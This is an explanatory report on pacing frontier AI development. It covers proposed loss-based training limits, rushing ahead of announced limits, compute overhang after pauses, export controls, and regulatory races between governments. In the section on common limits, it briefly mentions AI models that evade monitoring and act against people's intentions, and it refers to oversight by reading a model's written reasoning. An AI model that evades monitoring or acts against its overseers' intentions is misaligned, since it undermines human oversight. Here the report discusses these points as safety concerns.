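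*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that some launches had slipped. The company was moving more than 100 staff from capabilities work to safety and security, having moved dozens in earlier months. It also would not use any model that advances the frontier in research on better ones for 14 days after training it.

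Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is less substantial compared with the recent acceleration. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the remaining 46 weeks at double speed would still produce about 1.77 times the earlier annual progress (2 × 46 ÷ 52). Progress also did not stop completely, because the company could continue work on its existing models.

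Charts of unreleased models are direct evidence that work continued. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes charts that include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's equivalent chart also includes an unreleased model from November. Slower releases had therefore widened the gap between the models available to the public and those the developers had.

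Other developers showed little sign of slowing down. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI that improves AI. The White House Accord had followed the calls on 29 September, but it set no common limit on the speed of development.

### Trying to agree on a limit

A common rule needs a measure that every developer accepts. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed that developers track how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

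Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possibility for what comes next. The loss is the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, and perplexity expresses the same result on another scale:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

perplexity = e^loss

Here p(1) is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and N is the number of tokens. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

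Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when a model's loss on test text from OpenAI's own code reaches roughly 0.68–0.70. He proposed that developers commit to common limits and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for passing a limit is having a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

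OpenAI's figures also show why he thinks the matter is urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Most of this acceleration came before the September calls, so it cannot show whether the calls slowed OpenAI.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader proposal. They wrote that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

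Perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 90. The one that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.69 and seems much closer to the limit. Dividing the penalty by the number of characters instead would avoid this, but developers would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

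Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to using loss as the main limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. His examples, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), compare OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

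Companies could also change their training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Besides loss, he wants developers to track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

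A limit on computing power would have problems too. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models above that threshold to the government.

Publishing these figures could encourage competition. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's curve shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed three unreleased models. Competitors that had underestimated either company now have a reason to hurry, though any that had feared a larger secret lead may feel less pressure.

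## Rushing before a limit and catching up after it

The limits OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in late 2026 have no starting date. Once a date is set, companies may rush before the limit takes effect. If the limit is temporary, they may also buy chips while it is in force and use them to catch up afterwards. Either response would undo part of the intended slowdown.

### Why people rush

Anticipation effects arise because acting before a limit starts is cheaper than acting afterwards, so people who had planned to act later do so early. Activity rises before the limit and drops once the limit starts. A company deciding whether to rush can compare two amounts:

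gain from rushing = p × cost avoided − extra cost of acting early

Here p is the probability that the limit takes effect on the announced date. Suppose a developer plans to train a model in September, and a rule due in July would add $50 million in testing costs. The developer could avoid those costs by training in May, but renting chips at short notice would cost an extra $20 million. If it is certain the rule will take effect in July (p = 1), rushing saves $30 million. If it puts p at 30%, rushing avoids only $15 million in expected testing costs, which is less than the extra cost of the chips, so it keeps to its schedule.

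So the limit has to be credible, and companies need enough time to act before it starts. They must also be able to do the work earlier. A company can order chips early if suppliers have them, but it cannot train a model in May with a method its researchers won't discover until August. Finally, the limit must not apply to the early work. If the July rule also covered models trained in May, the developer would gain nothing by hurrying.

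### Nuclear tests and woodpeckers

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, days after finishing its most extensive series of tests to date. On 22 August President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend its tests for a year from 31 October. In the ten weeks before the suspension began, the Atomic Energy Commission ran 19 tests in Nevada. Thirteen of them took place in the last 15 days, including five on 29 and 30 October.

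Most of these explosions were small, and the Commission would probably have carried out some of the tests later anyway. The burst is therefore better evidence of earlier testing than of more testing overall. An earlier series of 35 tests, mostly in the Pacific, had begun in April, so Eisenhower's announcement did not cause it, although a ban had been under discussion for some time.

The moratorium also ended with a burst of testing. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series that included the largest explosions ever set off. The United States followed within weeks and began testing year-round. Relations between the two countries had worsened by then, which would have encouraged testing even without a backlog of postponed tests.

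Landowners offer better data because there are many of them. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from damaging the habitat of a protected species that lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner can legally cut the trees before the birds arrive but not afterwards. In the mid-1990s, protecting the habitat of one colony could cost the owner $30,000–200,000 in lost timber.

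Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They estimated that an owner with 50-year-old pines had a 44.1% chance of cutting them in that period if there were no woodpeckers within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171 colonies within that distance. Owners also cut their trees 2.5–3.3 years younger in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a small number of owners probably cut much earlier, while most changed nothing.

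The result is weaker and not statistically significant when they count only colonies within five miles. Restrictions may already have stopped some owners that close from cutting. The woodpecker case also has no announced date, only a risk that grows as the birds come nearer.

Two other cases involve a public announcement. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimated that after the government published a map of proposed habitat, landowners developed their land about a year sooner. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15–20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

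The rush does not always happen. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), found little early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s. In 1992 the government had roughly halved the area an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it introduced a scheme that shielded owners from new restrictions. Protection reduced logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where timber companies did not own the land and could not simply decide to cut everything early.

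### The green paradox

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn applied the same reasoning to climate policy in 2008 and called the result the green paradox. If owners of coal, oil and gas expect carbon taxes to rise every year, they expect their reserves to be worth less later, so they sell more now. The extra supply lowers prices, and emissions rise in the short run because of a policy meant to cut them.

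Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested this on the American Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 and which first limited power plants' sulphur emissions in 1995. Coal prices fell between those years, as Sinn's theory predicts. The researchers found some sign that power plants burned more coal, but none that the plants burned more of the high-sulphur coal that the programme would affect most. Long-term supply contracts and other regulations seem to have limited the plants' ability to respond.

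Derek Lemoine, another economist, studied the collapse of a climate bill in the US Senate in April 2010. Coal futures rose when the bill collapsed, which suggests that the prospect of it had been holding prices down. Lemoine calculated that the expectation of a law may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions before the collapse. That is about 0.2% of annual US emissions, so the effect, if real, was tiny.

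Expecting a limit can also discourage investment. A new mine takes years to pay for itself, and a company that expects weak demand may never open it. Similarly, an AI developer that expects strict limits on training in 2029 has a reason to use its existing chips harder in 2028, but less reason to start building a data centre that would open in 2029. Announcing limits far in advance could therefore speed up training while reducing investment.

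### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese purchases ahead of American export controls are the clearest example in AI of rushing before a limit. The best figures are for high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the United States first restricted exports of advanced versions of this memory to China as a whole in December 2024.

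Buyers had expected the US curbs. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been buying more of Samsung's high-end memory chips since early that year. One source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from these chips in the first half of 2024.

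According to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), the American government signalled the controls for nine months, during which Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung. It then left a month between announcing the rules and enforcing them, during which Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million, roughly ten times the earlier monthly rate. At eight stacks per processor, the 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

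Chinese demand for AI chips was already growing quickly, so companies would have bought part of the first 6 million without any threat of controls, but growing demand does not explain a tenfold jump in the last month. The stockpiled memory can't be used to train AI models until Huawei has processors to pair with it. The stockpile therefore postponed the shortage that the controls were meant to cause, but it may have had little effect on the speed of Chinese AI development in 2024.

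Companies also tried to stockpile processors. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. That October, the United States restricted the Nvidia chips then sold in China, before the 2024 deliveries could begin.

Sales of chipmaking tools are harder to interpret. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, went from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, shortly before new Dutch licensing rules took full effect. ASML said it was filling old orders from China while customers elsewhere delayed theirs, which would have raised China's share even without a rush. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that CXMT, China's leading maker of standard memory chips, probably has enough equipment to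 produce high-bandwidth memory through 2026 or 2027.

### Releases around the AI Act's date for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act created a similar opportunity for developers. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document these models, summarise their training data and, for the most capable ones, assess serious risks. But models on the European market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer could gain two years by releasing a model just before the duties began.

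Frontier developers did not visibly try to use this. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Google released Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of Gemini 2.5, on 1 August. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed on 5 August. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, on 7 August. If the extra two years had been worth much to OpenAI, it would have had strong reason to release GPT-5 a week earlier.

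Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence. The European Commission's guidance generally treats further training by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the update may have kept the May release date of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A handful of releases is also too few to rule out a small effect. Developers watch each other closely, and the cluster in early August may have had more to do with GPT-5 than with the EU's rules.

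The extra time was probably worth little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, and the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions until August 2026. Developers also replace their best models within months, so few people will still use an exempted model in 2027, and the exemption is a poor reason to launch one before it is ready.

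### How chips let a developer catch up

A limit on AI development usually doesn't restrict data centre construction. Chips keep arriving, so a developer that slows down or stops has more of them when it speeds up again. People who worry about this call it a compute overhang.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan works out how much delay survives. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, with half of its computing power devoted to making models more capable, a developer gets through this period in 18 months. If it devotes a smaller share to that research throughout, it finishes after T months:

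e^(γT) = 1 + (x0 ÷ x)^ε × (e^(γT0) − 1)

T0 is the 18 months at full speed, x0 is the original research share of 50%, and x is the new share. The exponent ε measures how much research speeds up with more computing power. Gan sets it to 1/2, so four times the computing power only doubles the speed. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so research capacity doubles every twelve months and γ is ln 2 ÷ 12 per month.

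The formula comes from a simple requirement. To finish the period, the developer must accumulate a fixed amount of research, however long that takes. Its capacity grows by e^γ each month, so the amount accumulated by month T is proportional to x^ε × (e^(γT) − 1). Setting this equal to the amount accumulated in 18 months at full speed gives the equation above. If the developer halves its research share to 25%:

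e^(γ × 18) = 2^1.5 = 2.83

e^(γT) = 1 + 2^(1/2) × (2.83 − 1) = 3.59

T = ln 3.59 ÷ γ = 22.1 months

Halving the share thus delays the end by only about four months. The first reason is that half the computing power still gives 71% of the research speed. At a constant 71% of the speed, the work would take 25.5 months, and the growth in chips saves a further 3.4 months because more of the work happens when chips are plentiful. The formula gives these results for deeper cuts:

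| Share of computing power for capability research | Research speed for the same chips and models | Length of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 18 months |
| 25% | 71% | 22.1 months |
| 12.5% | 50% | 26.6 months |
| 5% | 32% | 33.1 months |

A full pause loses much of its effect in the same way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the equation for a pause of d months that begins in month z:

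e^(γT) = e^(γT0) + e^(γz) × (e^(γd) − 1)

For a 12-month pause at the start, the right side is 2.83 + 1, or 3.83, and the period ends after 23.2 months instead of 30, so the developer makes up almost seven of the twelve months. If the pause begins in month 15, the period ends after 28.6 months, because the developer has little work left to use the extra chips on. A six-week halt at the start, about as long as Anthropic's training delay of November 2026, would delay the end by only about 15 days.

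These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The 18-month figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year. Epoch AI estimates that the figure for chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged and a 12-month pause, the period would end after 24.7 months, so the catching up does not depend on Gan's exact growth rate.

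The overhang depends on companies continuing to buy chips, which Gan assumes they will do whatever the rule. This assumption is reasonable for a short pause, because companies order chips and build data centres long in advance and can use them to serve customers. But during a pause of several years, investors might stop paying for chips that no new model could use, which would make the overhang smaller.

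A growing stock of chips also makes a pause between countries harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), when a pause begins, a country six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, which leaves the leader less time to respond if the other country secretly resumes.

### What a pause can still achieve

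A pause in capability research can be useful even if developers later catch up, because safety research can continue during the pause and faster progress afterwards does not erase what it teaches. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at its usual level cuts the danger from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been.

How much this helps depends on whether lessons from today's models still apply to stronger ones. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start, during which the developer moves its research computing power into safety, before resuming at its original pace. This lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge no longer applies by the end of the period, the risk falls only to about 31%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and Gan chose the productivity to match another judgement by the AI Futures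 Project.

### Limits that leave less room for either

The simplest way to prevent a rush is to give little notice. Grunewald and Akula recommend this for export controls and accept that allies may object if Washington does not consult them first. A sudden start has bigger drawbacks for rules on developers, because companies need time to set up tests and investors who fear surprise rules may hold back. Parliaments also debate laws in public, so a government can surprise companies only with rules it can issue by itself.

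A government can instead announce a limit early and remove the reward for acting before it starts. The scheme for landowners with woodpeckers works this way. According to News From The States, an American news outlet, officials first count the birds on a property. The owner must keep enough habitat for that number, but may remove the nesting trees of any additional birds after giving 60 days' notice. Since new arrivals no longer bring lasting restrictions, the owner has no reason to cut the trees early.

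An AI law could apply the same duties to old and new models from the same day, instead of giving old models two extra years to comply. It could also limit how companies use chips for training, instead of how many they buy, so that the limit also covers stockpiled chips.

A pause with a fixed date also freezes competitors in the order they hold on that day, which gives each of them an incentive to be ahead when it starts. Limits tied to capability, like those OpenAI proposed in November 2026, weaken this incentive. A developer that is behind can continue up to the same limit as everyone else, so a small lead at the start is less valuable.

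Preventing the catch-up requires rules that apply after a pause ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during a year-long pause, so a developer could resume at its original pace with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. Limiting the developer to 12.5% would preserve the full year of delay. Limiting it to a fixed amount of computing power would be stricter than limiting it to a fixed share. By the same arithmetic, a developer that kept its research computing power at the starting amount would need 31.7 months instead of 18.

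AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes minimum shares for other uses, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. It also lists ways companies could get around a complete pause, such as producing training data to use later and continuing to find cheaper ways to run models. It therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, with auditors and whistleblowers to check compliance.

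Slowing the growth of computing power itself would reduce the overhang at its source. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares a continuation of past growth with the slower growth implied by OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending on computing power. In the slower case, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates look late after the acceleration of 2026, and the estimate assumes that AI does not set off runaway progress through better software alone. Limiting chips would also be the most expensive of these designs, since the same chips serve paying customers.

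## How rival governments respond

The American export controls of October 2022 limit China's supply of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A government that loses access to a technology can pay its own companies to replace it, so a restriction meant to slow a rival may increase the rival's investment. A government may also loosen its own rules on AI developers if it thinks looser rules give a rival an advantage.

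Governments can easily claim to be responding to a rival, because a foreign threat is a popular reason for a subsidy or a repeal that they want anyway. Dates can rule out some of these claims, since a decision made before the foreign measure can't be a response to it.

### What export controls cost American suppliers

American companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to supply certain goods to foreign organisations on its lists. The department usually refuses licences to supply those on the main list, the Entity List. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the New York Federal Reserve, compared American suppliers of newly listed Chinese companies with similar American exporters whose Chinese customers were not listed.

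The event study covers 250 cases from 2010 to 2022. After a listing, the suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of −2.5%, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell compared with similar companies, and banks tightened lending to them. However, their capital expenditure did not fall significantly.

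The American suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. They even dropped Chinese customers that were not on any export-control list, perhaps because those customers might resell the goods or be listed next. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the New York Fed's summary of the work, reports that the suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers with others at home or in allied countries within three years. The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They found new suppliers in China, and their suppliers outside the United States earned more.

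The main year-by-year comparisons may favour clear losses because they include a supplier only if the first listing of its customer also caused its worst share-price reaction. This rule excludes 17 of 156 suppliers. The economists found similar but noisier results when they included them.

The October 2022 rule was different because it covers a class of chips, regardless of who in China buys them. It also came just before a boom in which Nvidia had more orders than chips. Nvidia could sell Microsoft the chips it couldn't sell Baidu, so the rule may have cost it little at first and brought American developers their chips sooner. The restrictions became more costly to Nvidia when the United States extended them to chips it had designed for China. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the latest restriction would cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

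In the longer term, American suppliers could lose the Chinese market altogether. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models this case and assumes that companies in Europe, China and the rest of Asia pick up the lost sales. It also assumes that American controls don't cover foreign goods made with American technology, although they already do for advanced AI chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that buyers outside China may also avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, finds that managers of American mutual funds respond to new controls by selling shares in companies that export to China.

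### China's chip funds

China's best-known chip fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Fortune (2024) gives the size of its three phases. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third, which was incorporated on 24 May 2024, according to Fortune's first report on it (2024). Smaller funds have followed. Chip companies launched one as American controls tightened (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). China Life, a state insurer, is financing almost all of another (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*).

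| Date | Fund | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Big Fund, first phase | 138.7 billion yuan |
| 2019 | Big Fund, second phase | 204.1 billion yuan |
| May 2024 | Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |
| June 2026 | Chip companies' private equity fund | 3.91 billion yuan |
| July 2026 | China Life's planned share of a 5 billion yuan fund | 4.999 billion yuan |

In June 2026, China's Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, after a record buyout (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). Government investment like this can change who owns existing factories without adding new ones.

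China planned much of the investment before the October 2022 rule. The first phase of the Big Fund began eight years before the rule, and the later phases followed at five-year intervals. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026) lists the fund's chip self-sufficiency targets as 40% in 2020 and 70% in 2025.

The third phase was unusually large, however, and its size gives a rough idea of how much the controls might have added. The second phase was 47% larger than the first. The third would have been about 300 billion yuan if it had grown by the same percentage, or about 270 billion if it had grown by the same number of yuan. The actual fund was 44–74 billion yuan (roughly $6–10 billion) larger than these figures. This estimate is crude because it relies on only two earlier phases. The second phase, in 2019, may also have been partly a response to American controls, since the United States put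 Huawei on the Entity List that May. If so, the estimate is too low.

Chips remain a priority for China. In September 2026 its government put "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first in its plan for the electronics industry for 2026–30, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), a state media report. American export controls give Beijing a good reason to pursue this goal, but it already had the goal when it could still buy the chips.

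### Faster self-sufficiency, less computing power

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that American pressure is speeding up Chinese innovation. It cites a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 on technology with both civilian and military uses, which found that the controls led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Those controls came before the AI chip rule, though, and a company with better inventions can still lack the machines to make the best chips.

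A stronger argument for CEPA's view is that the controls gave Huawei and its competitor Cambricon customers. The Big Fund could pay for factories before 2022, but Chinese AI developers had little reason to buy a domestic chip while they could import a better one from Nvidia. The new customers help pay for the next design, and their engineers find faults in the current one.

Domestic chips held more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, although Nvidia still dominated frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Analysts expect the domestic share to reach 90% (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). American controls don't explain the whole change, because Beijing also pushes companies to buy Chinese chips (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s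 AI chip market*).

Domestic chipmakers' share of the Chinese market can also rise while Chinese companies get fewer chips overall. Suppose that without export controls, Chinese companies would have bought 90 Nvidia chips and 10 domestic ones. If the controls cut the Nvidia chips to 15 while domestic makers double their output to 20, the domestic share rises from 10% to 57%, but the total falls from 100 chips to 35.

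China has much less computing power than the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Export controls may not be the main reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites private AI investment in 2024 of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Chinese state funding narrows that gap, but China might have had far fewer AI chips than the United States even with free access to Nvidia's.

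Still, Chinese developers say that losing access to the chips hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's later success is weak evidence against this, because the company used Nvidia's H800, a powerful chip that the controls allowed until October 2023. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

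The US chip export controls that began in 2022 have probably both reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, once their stockpiles ran down, and brought forward orders for Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would have paid for most of the factories anyway. So far the controls have more likely slowed Chinese AI development than sped it up. That could reverse in the 2030s if guaranteed customers help Huawei catch up with Nvidia sooner than it otherwise would have.

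### Loosening rules to keep up

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". When DeepSeek's app topped the American download chart the following week, his AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that its model showed Trump was right to revoke the order. He argued that the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

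DeepSeek's success cannot have caused the repeal, because Republicans had already promised it in their July 2024 platform. Chinese rules weren't looser, either. China has required security assessments for public chatbots since August 2023, and Abiri reports that Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot to be approved. Trump and Sacks may have sincerely feared Chinese technology, but they used China's governance as an excuse for the repeal.

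European governance was a more genuine concern for the US government. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that he also criticised EU laws on privacy and online services, under which American companies can face very large fines. The Trump administration then lobbied against implementing the AI Act. Here the US was trying to make other governments loosen their rules, instead of loosening its own to match.

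American pressure may have led Britain to replace "safety" with "security" in its AI institute's name after Paris, but a week before Trump took office, the government had already published a plan to make Britain an AI power. The institute also dropped its work on bias and free speech, subjects that Trump's supporters often attack. The institute had never had the power to block a model, so the change gave developers little extra freedom. The United States renamed its own institute a few months later and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

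The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though Tanner and colleagues report that its transparency rules took effect in August 2026. The European Commission's official reason was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Kraus traces Europe's doubts back to late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. France had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. Fear of falling behind other countries' companies thus influenced European policy before Trump's election, as did the interests of one French company. The delay makes little difference to frontier developers, because the duties for general-purpose models were already in force.

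Governments also respond to dependence on foreign companies by funding domestic ones. In April 2026 Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British AI companies, typically for £1–10 million each, and offers them time on public supercomputers. The hyperscalers together spend £500 million in less than eight hours. The fund grew out of the January 2025 plan, and reliance on American technology explains it better than any foreign rule or summit does.

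Fear of a rival does not always lead to looser rules. In June 2026, although competition with China had not eased, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

### Does loosening the rules pay?

Abiri argues that it is unwise for a country to drop safety rules to win an AI race. Doing so would help the country only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, the rules slow development enough to matter, and coming first adds more security than poorly governed AI takes away. Abiri disputes all three premises.

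The best evidence on whether leads last comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. The best American model's lead there over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A follower needs much less money than the leader did because researchers change jobs, many developers publish their models' weights, and running a model of a given ability became 280 times cheaper in about two years.

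But people may not notice the difference between two good chatbots even when one is much better at difficult work. The comparison also predates the acceleration of 2026. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow. Abiri's evidence can even support the other side, because if rivals catch up within months, a country that slows down alone will lose its lead just as fast.

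The second premise is that rules slow developers down substantially. Abiri replies that well-designed rules can speed companies up. In a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision, approval took 40% less time than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992.

These examples compare good regulation with slow regulation rather than with no regulation. The American drug regulator got faster partly because drug companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. A 9.9-month review would still be longer than the roughly four-month gap between the best closed AI models and their freely downloadable rivals. Abiri's own example of Baidu's six-month wait also shows that AI rules can delay a developer considerably. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks,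 so such delays may have been largely limited to the early months.

Abiri argues that deregulation weakens security by removing protections against disinformation, biological weapons and, eventually, AI that nobody controls. Some people want democracies to develop the most powerful AI first so that they can shape its values, but Abiri answers that other states could steal or copy it. This is a strong argument against dropping every rule, but some safeguards slow AI developers much less than others. A law that makes laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA hardly slows them, and a government could keep it while dropping a licensing scheme that does slow them. Domestic rules also do little against a foreign group using a model it has already downloaded.

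If Abiri is right on all three points, each country would gain by regulating alone, whatever its rivals do, and would not need an agreement. The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a play on nuclear deterrence, suggests a different problem, in which each country gains a little by loosening its rules but all of them lose when everyone does it. Agreements matter in that case. Which description fits depends mainly on how much a particular safety rule slows development, and evidence from banks and drug companies can't settle that for frontier AI.

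### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. Abiri describes a similar cycle, drawing on the security dilemma from international relations. In this dilemma, one state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less secure.

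American officials might say they must beat China, and Chinese officials might take this as a threat and fund more domestic AI. American companies could then cite that funding to argue for looser rules. There is evidence for some of these steps. In a March 2025 submission to the American government, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and criticised state AI laws as a burden. The next month President Xi Jinping urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. China's UN ambassador had already accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony.

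Evidence that one side's words changed the other side's decisions is missing. In a 2017 plan, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so OpenAI was describing a real ambition, even if it also had a commercial interest in doing so. Kraus reports that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT's release, which fits the simpler explanation that people talk about a race because companies are visibly competing. Export controls are also a more plausible trigger for a Chinese response than speeches, because they took away something China was using.

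The 1960 American election campaign is a clearer case of claims that went beyond the facts. John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had only 10–25 launchers for them, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force. Military planners had other reasons for wanting the missiles, but the supposed Soviet lead had made a large programme politically easy.

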